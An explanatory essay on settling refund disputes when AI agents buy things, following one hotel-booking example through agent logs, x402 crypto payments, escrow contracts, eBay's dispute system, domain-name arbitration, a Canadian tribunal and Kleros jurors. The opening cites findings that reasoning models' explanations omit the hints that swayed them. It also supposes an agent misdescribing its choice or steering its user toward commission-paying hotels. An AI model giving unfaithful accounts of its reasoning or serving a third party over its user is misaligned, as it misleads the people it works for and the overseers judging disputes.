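Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old and the rates for newer ones may differ, but an arbiter has no easy way to tell which explanations are accurate. An agent that takes the first offer, as many did in Magentic Marketplace,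 might well describe its choice as the best value.

A log of an agent's actions is better evidence than what the agent wrote. If the log shows that Ana's agent never opened the cancellation terms, the agent's statements about them hardly matter.

Ana's provider could also rerun the booking. In an invented example, suppose the provider gives the agent the same messages 100 times, and the agent books the room 90 times. The provider then changes "flexible" to "non-refundable" and runs the test again. If the agent now books the room only 2 times in 100, the hotel's wording very likely caused the mistake. If it still books the room 90 times, it is ignoring cancellation terms and the provider has a fault to fix. Ana can't run this test herself. It needs the original version of the model and everything the agent saw, so it gets harder as providers retire old models.

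An arbiter should be able to settle a simple refund claim without knowing the agent's reasons, by comparing the refund condition in the mandate with the cancellation terms in the checkout. Reasons matter more when Ana suspects that her agent steered her toward a hotel that pays commission. Even then, comparing thousands of bookings with and without commissions would probably reveal more than the agent's explanation of a single booking.

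### Private instructions

The most complete log also reveals the most private information. Ana may have told her agent that she needs a refundable room because her mother is ill and she might have to cancel. She may also have mentioned her budget, health or employer. If she has to hand over the whole log to get $840 back, she may reasonably decide to drop the claim.

AP2 deals with part of this through selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal parts of a signed file and hide the rest behind hashes. The file can also include decoy hashes so that nobody can count the hidden parts. Under Verifiable Intent, no single participant sees the full record, according to Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments*.

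Selective disclosure protects shoppers on the many purchases that go well, but a dispute may require someone to reassemble the information that was disclosed separately. It can also create disputes. If Ana's agent wrongly treats her refund condition as irrelevant and withholds it, the hotel can truthfully reply that it never saw the condition.

An arbiter could read the relevant part of the log without showing it to the hotel, but the hotel would then have to answer evidence it couldn't see. For small claims, it might be better to disclose only the mandate, the checkout and the messages between the two agents, since the hotel has already seen most of that. The provider could store a hash of the full log at the time of purchase. If a larger claim later required the full log, the hash would reveal any changes made since then, but it couldn't prove that the log was complete to begin with.

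Privacy also gives a provider a respectable reason to delete records that might embarrass it. US federal courts can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, but generally only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. Ana would have little hope of proving that in a dispute over a hotel room. A card network or booking platform could adopt a stricter rule, under which a provider that can't produce the mandate has to accept the customer's account of it. Some customers would lie, but a provider could protect itself by keeping a copy of the mandate, which takes up only a few kilobytes.

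## What can be recovered when a payment is final?

Good records help Ana only if somebody can act on them. If her agent paid by card, her card issuer can take the $840 back through the card network even if the hotel objects. If her agent paid instead in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, ownership of the tokens is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and no single company can edit. Quoine could cancel B2C2's trades because it kept the exchange's books, but nobody has that control over a public blockchain.

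The hotel may still owe Ana a refund under contract law. But no issuer can file a chargeback for her, so if the hotel won't pay, she has to sue or give up, unless somebody arranged in advance to hold the money back.

### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced the x402 protocol in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anybody used. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe an agent buying data from a weather service:

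1. The agent asks the service's server for the data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, such as 0.01 USDC (a dollar stablecoin, so one cent).
3. The agent signs a payment for that amount and sends its request again with the payment attached.
4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that checks it and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
5. Once the transfer has gone through, the server sends the data.

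The payment settles in about a second, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*, and the agent needs no account with the seller.

x402's *Exact* describes the basic scheme, in which the seller names a fixed price and the buyer signs for exactly that amount. x402's *Payment Schemes* describes two others. Under "upto", the buyer signs for a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, so the buyer has to trust the seller to measure that use correctly. Under "batch-settlement", many tiny payments add up before anyone settles them on the blockchain.

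Coinbase describes "exact" and "upto" payments as irreversible once executed. The buyer's signature sends the tokens straight to the seller's address, and neither the buyer nor the facilitator can take them back. A refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to make. Batch settlement involves a deposit, but its purpose is to save on fees. Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that none of the three schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver.

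### What agents buy this way

Most x402 payments are too small to be worth a dispute. TRM Labs' *Who's actually paying* counts $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, an average of about 26 cents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which leaves out payments that look like tests or fake trading, counts $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to April 21, 2026, an average of about 14 cents.

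A few large payments pull these averages up. In August 2026 the median payment was 0.6 cents on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, and one cent on Polygon, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). The analytics firm Chainalysis found that 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026).

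The number of payments is a poor guide to how much agents really buy. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, warn against reading it as adoption, because an interested party can manufacture it. Bitquery found one wallet on Base that had sent 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days. That wallet and a similar loop on Polygon made up 83% of all the agent payments it found, which left about 2.2 million a month. (The $2.6 billion in its title is mostly people moving their own money between blockchains.)

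Making payment final is reasonable when an agent buys data for one cent. A fixed card fee would cost more than the data, and so would a minute of anyone's time spent on a complaint. If the data is bad, the agent can buy from someone else next time, and a spending cap limits the loss. An agent that bought useless data 10,000 times at a cent each would have wasted $100.

A one-cent purchase can cause a large loss. If Ana's agent pays a cent for a summary of the hotel's cancellation terms, and the summary wrongly describes the room as refundable, a one-cent refund wouldn't cover her loss if she cancelled. She would need compensation from the seller, if she could find it. According to Bitquery, fewer than 6% of the 80,642 sellers that took a payment on Base in July took one in August. Some of the others may only have changed addresses, and 97% of the busiest sellers were still trading. But a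 blockchain address has no name attached, so Ana couldn't tell from the address alone whom to sue.

Payments can also form chains. Ana's agent might pay a travel agent's software, which pays a search service, which pays for data. If the search service has already spent its share and the travel agent refunds Ana, the travel agent bears the loss. Visa says there is "no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong" in such a chain.

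### Payment without delivery

A buyer can also pay and get nothing even if nobody meant to cheat. A web server answers in a fraction of a second, but a blockchain transfer takes longer to become final, and x402 relies on the seller's software and the facilitator to coordinate the two. Li and colleagues found that when this coordination fails, a seller can deliver without being paid, or a buyer can pay and be refused. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also describes ways to get goods without properly paying for them. Both teams told the companies concerned and proposed fixes.

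The main difficulty in a dispute is that the blockchain publicly shows that the buyer paid, but not whether the server sent the data or whether the data was any good.

### Holding the money back

If nobody can reverse a payment, an alternative is to delay it. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the money until agreed conditions are met. On a blockchain, the holder is usually a smart contract, a program that holds and moves funds by fixed rules.

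Coinbase and the shopping platform Shopify released one in 2025, the Commerce Payments Protocol. It works much like a card payment, in which a hotel first reserves an amount on the guest's card and collects it later. An operator, which might be a payment company, gives the contract nearly all its instructions. Applied to Ana's room, it has these operations:

| Operation | What happens | Who may call it |
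|---|---|---|
| Authorize | The $840 moves from Ana's wallet into the contract for a limited time | The operator, using a payment that Ana's agent has signed |
| Capture | The contract pays the hotel, minus a fee within limits set in advance | The operator |
| Charge | Authorize and capture happen together, so the contract holds nothing | The operator |
| Void | The contract cancels the hold and returns the money to Ana | The operator |
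| Reclaim | Ana takes the money back after the hold has expired | Ana |
| Refund | Ana gets money back after capture, up to a set deadline | The operator |

The only thing Ana can do is reclaim the money, and only before the operator pays the hotel. After that she needs a refund, which only the operator can start and somebody has to fund. The contract prevents the operator from sending the money to an arbitrary address, but it doesn't check whether the hotel has a room for her. Her protection therefore depends heavily on who the operator is.

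*Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed adding this kind of hold to x402, and the project accepted the specification on May 13, 2026. Under the scheme, the merchant chooses who may capture, void or refund a payment. A shopping agent should check that choice before it pays, because a hotel could pick a company that always sides with hotels. It isn't clear how many sellers offer the scheme, and x402's overview still lists only the three schemes without a hold for delivery.

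Merchants already use the Commerce Payments Protocol for ordinary checkout on Base. Bitquery counted 168,506 authorizations there in August 2026, along with 168,413 captures, 109 voids and 70 refunds. Buyers can't call the refund function themselves, so the refund rate, about 4 in 10,000, measures how often operators sent money back rather than how often buyers asked. Some merchants may also give refunds outside the contract. Bitquery infers from the low rate that buyers are happy to keep what they bought, which may be right, but the rate alone doesn't show it. The counts cover all checkout payments, whether or not an agent made them.

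### The Agentic Settlement Protocol

Booking a hotel room adds a timing problem, because the hotel's booking system and the escrow contract track time separately. If the room hold expires first, Ana's money may remain in escrow for a room the hotel has already sold to someone else. If the escrow expires first, the hotel might confirm the room just as Ana takes her money back.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues address this in the Agentic Settlement Protocol, a design for driving an escrow like the one above. They work at XDC AI, the company that would operate the first version. The operator runs a connector, a piece of software that links the escrow to the hotel's booking system, and each booking has three deadlines:

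- The issue deadline is the last moment at which the connector may tell the hotel to confirm the room.
- The escrow expiry is when Ana can take her money back.
- The hold expiry is when the hotel stops keeping the room for her.

They must satisfy this rule:

issue deadline + margin < escrow expiry ≤ hold expiry − clock error

The margin is the time needed to get a payment safely onto the blockchain after the hotel confirms. The proposed settings allow 60 seconds to send the transaction, 120 seconds for the blockchain to include it and 30 seconds for differences between clocks. The total, including the time the blockchain takes to make the payment final, is less than five minutes.

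Suppose Ana's agent asks for a room at 2:30 p.m. and the hotel holds one until 3:00. Allowing 30 seconds for clock error, the escrow must expire by 2:59:30, so the connector sets it to expire at 2:59:00. With the margin rounded up to five minutes, the issue deadline must be before 2:54:00, so the connector chooses 2:53:00. The signed offer includes the hold, escrow and issue deadlines. At 2:31 Ana's agent accepts, and $840 moves into escrow. At 2:32 the connector tells the hotel to confirm. The hotel returns a confirmation number, and the operator captures the payment.

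Suppose the hotel's system goes down at 2:32 and recovers at 2:55. The hotel is still holding the room, but the connector won't confirm it because the payment might not become final before 2:59. The operator voids the hold, or Ana reclaims her money at 2:59. If the hotel instead confirms just before the 2:53 cutoff, its payment should be final by 2:58, a minute before Ana could reclaim it.

This depends on the operator meeting its own time limits. If its systems fail after the hotel has confirmed, the payment may arrive too late for the contract to accept it, and Ana could have both the room and the $840. Under this design, the operator must then pay the hotel, which seems fair because the operator sets the margin and runs the system that failed.

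### Who says the hotel delivered?

The contract also needs a way to determine when the hotel has earned its money. The protocol has four levels of proof, and the offer states which one applies.

| Level | What triggers payment | Whom Ana has to trust | Time to challenge | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A result that the blockchain can check | Nobody's word, only the code and the blockchain | None | Digital assets |
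| Data commitment | A receipt signed by the operator's connector, based on the seller's system | The operator and the seller's system | About 24 hours | Travel, shipped goods |
| Attested | The seller's signed statement | The seller | About 72 hours | Custom orders, work at a customer's home |
| Subjective | The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | The buyer or the arbiter | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

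Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that a smart contract "serves simultaneously as the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". That is nearly true at the deterministic level. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation, and the contract pays after checking a mathematical proof that the work is complete. Xu favors this arrangement because nobody can sue an agent, but people can sue its principal. The arrangement also doesn't work for a hotel booking, because no mathematical proof exists that a clean room is waiting.

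Travel falls under data commitment. The receipt proves that the connector reported a confirmed booking at a certain time, and nobody can alter the report afterward. It doesn't prove that the booking exists. A traveler is unlikely to check a June reservation within a day of making it in January, but her agent could look up the confirmation number with the hotel immediately. If the hotel has no such booking, the operator has signed a false receipt and Ana has the evidence to challenge it.

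At this level the hotel is paid when it confirms the room, before Ana stays there, so the operator has to fund later refunds from other sources. It draws first on the hotel's balance, then on a reserve withheld from the hotel's earlier sales, then on recent payments not yet released to the hotel, and finally on its own pool. In the paper's sample settings, the operator takes a 1.5% fee, keeps 5% in reserve and delays the rest by a week. On Ana's booking, the hotel would pay a $12.60 fee, receive $785.40 after a week and get the remaining $42 only after the refund period ended. The operator also stops accepting bookings for a seller whose possible refunds exceed a cap, which protects the pool but could limit a small hotel's sales in a busy season.

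Mohammadkhani and colleagues haven't yet measured a working version of this design, so the five-minute margin is an estimate. They plan to run thousands of simulated bookings with deliberate failures, such as a crash between the hotel's confirmation and the payment.

### ERC-8183

The subjective level leaves the decision to a person or program that judges the work. *ERC-8183*, a proposed Ethereum standard for jobs between agents, is built entirely around such a judge. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) published it in February, and it was still a draft in late November. A client puts money into a contract, a seller does the work, and an evaluator, whom the client names when creating the job, decides whether the seller gets paid.

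Suppose a client's agent offers $50 for a translation. The agent can cancel freely until it funds the job, but it can't withdraw afterward, which protects a seller who has started work. Once the seller submits the translation, the evaluator either completes the job, which releases the $50 to the seller, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client. If the job is still undecided when its deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

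The evaluator can be a third party, a smart contract or the client itself. A client that evaluates its own job can take the translation, reject it and keep the $50. The client also ends up with both if the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, even if the translation is excellent. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes, and their draft provides no appeal. For valuable jobs, they suggest choosing evaluators by reputation or making them put up a deposit.

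The sample code can also give evaluators a reason to approve bad work. If the contract's administrator sets a fee for evaluators, an evaluator collects it when it marks a job complete but gets nothing for rejecting one. A flat fee for either decision would avoid this, though the client would then pay something even for a rejected job.

### Ana's room, paid for instantly or through escrow

With a basic x402 payment, the seller has Ana's $840 about a second after her agent signs. If the hotel doesn't exist, she has a complete record of paying someone but probably no way to get the money back. If the hotel exists but described a non-refundable rate as flexible, she can ask for a refund in May, but the hotel can refuse.

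The Agentic Settlement Protocol would do better if the hotel never confirmed the room, because Ana would get her money back within half an hour without anybody hearing a complaint. It should also help if the rate really was refundable. Once the hotel's system accepted the cancellation, the operator could refund Ana from the reserve or its own pool, even if the hotel had run out of money. A fake hotel might still send a fake confirmation, so the operator would have to check sellers before letting them join.

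It would do little about the word "flexible", however, because the hotel's own system calculates the refund, and the refund is zero for a rate recorded as non-refundable. Ana could challenge the booking for only about a day. The refund period normally lasts 30 days, or longer if the hotel's cancellation rules do, so for a January booking at this rate it would probably end in February. In May the contract would reject a refund even if the operator wanted to send one. The hotel might still owe Ana the money under consumer law, as Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, but it would have to pay her outside the protocol.

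The contract could instead hold the money until Ana's stay in June. She would be in a much stronger position, since the $840 would still be there when her trip fell through. But if the hotel borrows at 8% a year, waiting five months for the $840 would cost it $28, or about 3.3% of the price, and it would probably raise its rates to cover that. Ana would also be without the money for those five months.

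Someone would also have to decide whether "flexible" meant refundable. Ana and the hotel each have a reason to decide in their own favor. A booking site, a panel of paid jurors or an AI system could decide instead, but they would have to read the same messages and linked terms that a card issuer would have had to read. Escrow makes the decision easy to enforce, because the money is already in the contract, but it doesn't help anyone decide correctly. Under rules like those of ERC-8183, a wrong decision would be final.

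If Ana's own agent ignored a clear "non-refundable" label, a fair arbiter would release the money to the hotel. Her complaint would be against her agent provider, which has no money in escrow. The escrow could not cover the extra $260 for a last-minute room either, unless the hotel or the agent provider had also put down a deposit.

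## What does online dispute resolution show about handling small claims at scale?

Someone still has to decide whether "flexible" meant refundable, and Ana has to think it's worth asking. Online dispute resolution (ODR) handles complaints through software, using methods that range from automated negotiation to a decision by a remote human. Companies and governments have run ODR systems since the late 1990s, so ODR has a much longer record than anything built for agents.

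A claim is worth filing only if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of winning, V is the sum at stake and c is the cost of pursuing the claim, including the claimant's time. Dividing c by V gives the lowest chance of winning at which filing makes sense. The table does this for two costs. The lower one, $2, is a few minutes spent on a free form. The higher one, $75, is roughly what a small-claims tribunal costs once the claimant counts some of her time. (British Columbia's charges C$75 for an online claim of up to C$3,000, according to Clicklaw's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Fees*.)

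| Claim | Chance needed if filing costs $2 | Chance needed if filing costs $75 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 data purchase | 67% | Never worth filing |
| $840 hotel booking | 0.24% | 8.9% |

Ana should file at either cost if she has at least a one-in-ten chance of winning. Someone who paid $3 for bad data would need a two-in-three chance for even the free form to be worth filling in, and usually won't file.

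A winner can sometimes recover the fee. In one British Columbia case, tribunal member David Jiang ordered the losing side to repay C$125 in fees on top of a C$1,350 debt. If Ana got the whole $75 fee back whenever she won, she would need only an 8.2% chance of winning to break even, and the buyer of the data would need a 96% chance. But a tribunal usually won't pay her for an evening spent gathering screenshots, and she still has to collect the money if she wins. If she has a 60% chance of winning and the hotel then has a 50% chance of paying, her chance of getting the money is 30%.

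Arbitration also costs money. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends five minutes on the $3 claim costs $2.50. Claims that small need to be decided by software, refunded automatically or combined. A buyer whose agent made 300 bad $3 purchases from the same seller has a $900 claim, which is large enough to justify a reviewer's time.

### eBay and PayPal

Colin Rule became eBay's first full-time employee for dispute resolution in 2003. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017), he writes that the average dispute involved about $100 and that it's hard to persuade anyone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute. So eBay covered the cost of the system and justified the expense by the customer-service calls it saved and the extra buying it encouraged.

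The process for buyers had four stages. The deadlines here come from eBay's 2014 policy, which *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes in detail.

1. **Diagnosis.** A series of forms asks whether the item failed to arrive or didn't match its description, and what the buyer wants done about it. Complaints that the policy doesn't cover stop here.
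2. **Negotiation.** Software turns the buyer's answers into a first message to the seller. The buyer gets no blank box to fill, because Rule's team had found that an angry first message usually spoiled the whole exchange. The seller writes the first free message.
3. **Decision.** If the two haven't settled after three business days, the buyer can ask eBay to decide, and eBay replies within 48 hours.
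4. **Payment.** A buyer who wins gets back the price and the original shipping. PayPal, which eBay owned at the time, could take the money from the seller's account without waiting for the seller to send it.

eBay handled more than 60 million disputes a year, and software alone resolved 90% of them, according to Rule's slides in the National Archives. That is less impressive than it sounds. Tens of millions of these disputes began when the winner of an auction didn't pay, and the seller mostly wanted back eBay's fee of 1% or 2% of the price. The buyer could pay, show that he had already paid, or ask to cancel. If he did nothing, the seller could give him a "strike", and too many strikes in a short time cost him his account. The software even granted every first appeal against a strike automatically, and 98% of appeals were first appeals.

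The 90% figure mostly shows that software can resolve unpaid bills over a dollar or two. It is weak evidence that software could judge what a hotel's agent meant by "flexible". eBay confirmed in ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015) that algorithms decided some disputes between buyers and sellers, but only those that met specific criteria. A parcel with no tracking number is an easy case of that kind.

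eBay also kept the claims narrow. The guarantee excluded services, so a hotel booking wouldn't have qualified, and buyers had to complain within 30 days of delivery. It never paid for further losses. Del Duca and his co-authors give the example of a phone whose faulty battery burns the buyer's family and sets fire to their home, where eBay would refund the price of the phone. A system like this could return Ana's $840 if it covered hotels, but she would have to look elsewhere for the extra $260.

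Perhaps the most useful thing eBay did with its disputes was to learn from them. Many buyers and sellers disagreed about who paid for return shipping, so Rule's team had the listing form changed to let sellers state their return terms, and showed those terms more prominently to buyers. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. A booking site that noticed 20 complaints about "flexible" rates could likewise add a refund field to every listing, which would also help the hundreds of guests who never complain.

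### Buyers after a dispute

Rule's team also had access to every purchase by eBay users, and used this data to see whether a dispute drove buyers away. *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (Rule, 2013) reports on several hundred thousand accounts. For each buyer active in a given month, the team divided spending in the three months afterward by spending in the three months before, so a ratio of 100% means no change.

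Buyers who filed a dispute that month had a ratio of about 114%, compared with about 108% for those who filed none. Buyers who had settled with the seller had the highest ratio, about 117%. Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending more than buyers who filed none, though the team had expected them to leave. Spending fell only among buyers whose disputes lasted more than six weeks, fewer than 1% of the accounts.

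Rule concludes that people trust a marketplace more once they have seen it deal with a problem. That's plausible, but buyers weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and those who file disputes may be newer or keener buyers whose spending would have risen anyway. The increase was much larger after a buyer's first dispute than after later ones, which fits both explanations. A fairer test would compare buyers who had the same problem and were randomly offered a fast or a slow process. Rule also designed the system and was running a company that sold similar ones at the time. The finding about delay is easier to believe because buyers had told eBay they would rather lose quickly than wait.

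### Who carries out the decision?

eBay's decisions meant something because PayPal could move the money. The Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) relies on control of a different asset. It deals with people who register a web address that copies somebody else's trademark. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, adopted the policy in 1999. Registrars, the companies that sell the addresses, write it into their customers' contracts, so everyone who registers an address has agreed to the procedure before any dispute arises.

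The policy covers only one kind of wrong. Under its text, which ICANN's *Draft Updates to Implement EPDP Curative Rights Recommendations* (2026) reproduces with some proposed additions, the trademark owner must prove that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. The panel can only cancel or transfer the address. The registrar carries out the decision after ten business days unless the holder has gone to court, so nobody has to find the holder or get him to cooperate.

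The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest body that hears these cases, handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025 (Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025*, 2026). WIPO reports that 79% of its 2024 cases ended in a transfer, 1% in a cancellation, 16% in a settlement or other early termination, and 4% in a rejected complaint. A decision usually comes about two months after filing (GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*).

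The policy is cheap only compared with a trademark lawsuit. WIPO charges $1,500 for a case with one panelist and up to five addresses, which is more than Ana's room cost. The policy also offers no compensation. In one 2025 case that WIPO describes, a fraudster using a lookalike address nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account. If the payment had gone through, the panel could have transferred the address but couldn't have ordered anyone to repay the money.

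British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided Moffatt's claim against Air Canada, relies on the courts to enforce its decisions because it does not control the money or goods in dispute. A claimant with a dispute of up to C$5,000 starts with a free online questionnaire, the Solution Explorer. People used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and a quarter of those sessions led to a claim, according to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal infers that many people solved their problem themselves, though others probably gave up. Those who file a claim can negotiate online, then with a case manager's help, and finally get a binding decision.

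Of the 4,715 small claims that the tribunal closed that year, 47% ended in a settlement or withdrawal and 23% in a final decision. Another 22% ended because one side failed to respond or broke the rules. A respondent who ignores a claim generally loses, because the tribunal assumes that he is liable. The order has the force of a Provincial Court order once the winner files it there, but she still has to collect the money. Some users complained that the tribunal doesn't collect it for them.

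The Civil Resolution Tribunal's low fees depend on taxpayers, since fees covered only about 4% of its expenses. Closing a dispute cost C$2,109 on average, though small claims generally cost less. The tribunal's budget hasn't kept up with demand. Small claims took 250 days on average, and the number still open rose from 4,589 in March 2025 to 5,264 in October (*CRT key statistics October 2025*) and 6,735 in one of the tribunal's monthly reports for 2026. In the user survey, 80% of respondents said the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only 51% thought it had been timely. Only 4% of those invited responded, so neither figure is very reliable.

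The European Union's online dispute resolution (ODR) platform didn't control the disputed money and had no court power to compel traders. EU law required online traders to link to the platform, but a complaint could proceed only if the trader agreed, according to the National Law Review. Between two and three million people visited the site each year. Only 2% of complaints got a positive reply from the trader, which left about 200 cases a year across the whole Union, according to the European Parliament. The EU decided that so few cases didn't justify keeping the platform and closed it on July 20, 2025.

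The formula shows why so few people would bother. If only 2% of traders agree to take part, Ana's $840 claim is worth at most $16.80, even if she is certain to win once the trader agrees. That estimate may be a little low, since some traders probably answered unhappy customers directly. The main difference from British Columbia is that a business could end a case on the EU platform by ignoring the complaint, whereas a business that ignores a claim at the tribunal usually loses.

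If a social network or marketplace removes a user's post, account or listing, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage in good faith and pays most of the cost, while the user pays little or nothing, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That figure doesn't measure how often the platforms complied by restoring the post. Platforms have also cooperated unevenly before a decision is made. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, has decided many cases for the user by default because the platform didn't send it the disputed content.

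Ana couldn't use these bodies to get a refund, because they deal with a platform's decisions about content and accounts. The hotel might be able to use one if a booking site removed its listing over her complaint.

### Do repeat players win?

Critics often object that private systems favor whoever uses them most. A hotel that has been through 200 disputes knows which evidence works, while Ana is seeing the form for the first time. The hotel also pays commission to the booking site that judges the dispute. Rule accepts that sellers had a systematic advantage on eBay for similar reasons, and says designers need to compensate for it.

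The domain-name policy has a more specific weakness. The trademark owner chooses which organization hears the case, so organizations that rule for trademark owners can expect more business. *Fair.com?* (2001), by law professor Michael Geist, found that complainants in early cases won 83% of the time before a single panelist but only 60% before panels of three, where both sides have a say in choosing the panelists. This gap suggests bias but is far from proving it, because a holder with a good defense has more reason to pay for a larger panel, and many holders of copycat addresses have no defense at all. The low share of complaints that WIPO's panels rejected in 2024, 4%, is also far from proof. A $1,500 fee keeps out many weak claims, so complainants should win most of the time even before perfectly neutral panelists.

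The National Arbitration Forum is a more worrying example. It handled huge numbers of credit-card debt cases under clauses that the lenders had written. The campaign group Public Citizen counted about 19,000 cases in California in which its arbitrators made a decision, and businesses won 94% of them. Many of those customers probably did owe the money. But in July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general sued the Forum, alleging that it had hidden its financial ties to the debt-collection industry, and within days it agreed to stop taking consumer cases. (It still hears domain disputes, under the name FORUM.)

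Being a repeat player can also be a weakness. Some people who bought cars on eBay admitted that the car was as described but threatened to leave a bad rating unless the seller gave them something extra. The buyer might not buy another car for five years, but a dealer who sold ten a month would have the rating on the front page of his profile for a long time and could lose more than $1,000 in sales, so he usually gave in.

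eBay's answer was an independent review of disputed ratings, which it modeled on the domain-name policy with one important change. eBay assigned the cases to three outside organizations in turn, so that neither side could shop for a friendly one. It also charged $130 per case to discourage sellers from challenging every bad rating. Rule doesn't report whether the outcomes became more even. Still, rotation costs almost nothing, and a booking site could easily adopt it for claims that are worth an outside decision. Publishing the results would help too. ICANN's policy requires panels to publish their decisions in full, which is how Geist could count them, whereas outsiders can't check whether eBay's largest sellers win more often than its small ones.

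Agents may reduce the hotel's advantage. Ana books only a few rooms a year, but her agent's provider might handle millions of bookings and know which complaints succeed. She would benefit from that experience in a dispute with the hotel, unless the provider earns commission from the hotel. She would get no such help if her complaint were against the provider.

### Agent marketplaces

Ana's chances would depend on where her agent happened to buy the room.

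| How the agent books | Who can return the $840 | What the hotel has agreed to in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Through a booking site that pays the hotel after the stay | The site | The site's rules on complaints |
| On the hotel's own website, by card | The issuer, through the card network | The network's chargeback rules |
| On the hotel's own website, by a basic x402 payment | Only the hotel | Perhaps nothing beyond its own terms |
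| Through an escrow contract | The operator, until the refund deadline | The contract's conditions |

The arrangement in the first row is closest to eBay's. The site holds the money, both sides have accepted its rules, and it can see every other booking at the same hotel. But agents still seem to do most of their buying on stores' ordinary web pages, where payment firms may be the only intermediaries between the buyer and the seller.

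A marketplace could keep the claims narrow enough for software to decide most of them. Software could check whether the checkout promised free cancellation until June 1, and whether Ana cancelled before then, about as easily as it checks a tracking number. It would be harder to decide whether the hotel's agent misled hers in conversation, and that would probably need a human, at least for a claim of $840. The system shouldn't consider whether she could have got a better room for $790.

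Filing will probably be the easiest part (a later section covers dispute protocols written for agents). If filing a claim costs an agent one cent, the $3 data purchase is worth disputing even with a 0.33% chance of winning, so buyers' agents might dispute nearly everything. The marketplace could require a 50-cent deposit that the buyer gets back only if she wins. Filing would then be worthwhile only if she had at least about a 15% chance of winning, which is low enough to allow honest complaints but high enough to discourage automatic ones. Even a small deposit on a larger claim could be a barrier for someone who can't spare the money, so the marketplace would need to waive it in some cases, as British Columbia's tribunal does with its fees.

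Ana and the hotel have both agreed in advance to the booking site's rules, but her agent provider may not have. In that case, if the hotel's agent clearly wrote "non-refundable", the site should find for the hotel and has no power to charge the provider. The domain-name system suggests a solution. ICANN could impose its policy on millions of strangers because everyone who wants a domain name has to go through a registrar. A large booking site could similarly refuse orders from any agent whose provider hadn't registered, agreed to accept the site's decisions and left a deposit. The site could then pay Ana's $840 from that deposit instead of taking it from a hotel that had described its room correctly.

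## Can paid anonymous jurors settle disputes over money held by code?

If Ana's agent and the hotel's agent deal directly through an escrow contract, there may be no booking site to decide what "flexible" meant. Kleros, a program on the Ethereum blockchain, draws volunteers by lot and pays them in cryptocurrency to decide such disputes. The escrow contract then pays out the $840 according to their vote.

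### How Kleros decides a case

Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, set out the procedure. For Ana's room it would go roughly like this:

1. Before anyone pays, the escrow contract names Kleros as its arbiter. It also fixes the number of jurors, the specialized court they come from, and the outcomes they can choose, such as "refund Ana" or "pay the hotel".
2. Ana raises a dispute in May, and somebody pays the jurors' fees. Under one possible arrangement both sides deposit the fee, the winner gets its deposit back, and a side that doesn't deposit loses by default.
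3. People who want to serve lock up, or stake, some of Kleros's own token, PNK. Kleros draws jurors at random in proportion to their stakes. Someone with 2% of the tokens in a court has a 2% chance at each seat and can fill more than one, so splitting the tokens among a thousand accounts gains nothing.
4. Both sides submit evidence. Each juror sends in a hash of their vote mixed with a random number, which hides the vote until the deadline, and then reveals it. (Courts for small disputes can skip the secrecy.)
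5. A side that dislikes the result can pay for a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one, so 3 jurors become 7, then 15, then 31.
6. Once the appeals end, the contract carries out the winning option. Jurors who voted for it share their round's fees, plus the deposits of the jurors who didn't.

### Why jurors might vote honestly

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth's only advantage over other places is that people expect each other to think of it. An answer people choose for this reason is now called a Schelling point.

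Kleros jurors earn money by voting with the majority, so they have to guess how the others will vote. The truth is a natural guess because they can each work it out from the same evidence. Wolters Kluwer's *What can mediators learn from Kleros* treats the jurors as unable to communicate, but Lesaege and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee that people using pseudonyms won't talk to each other.

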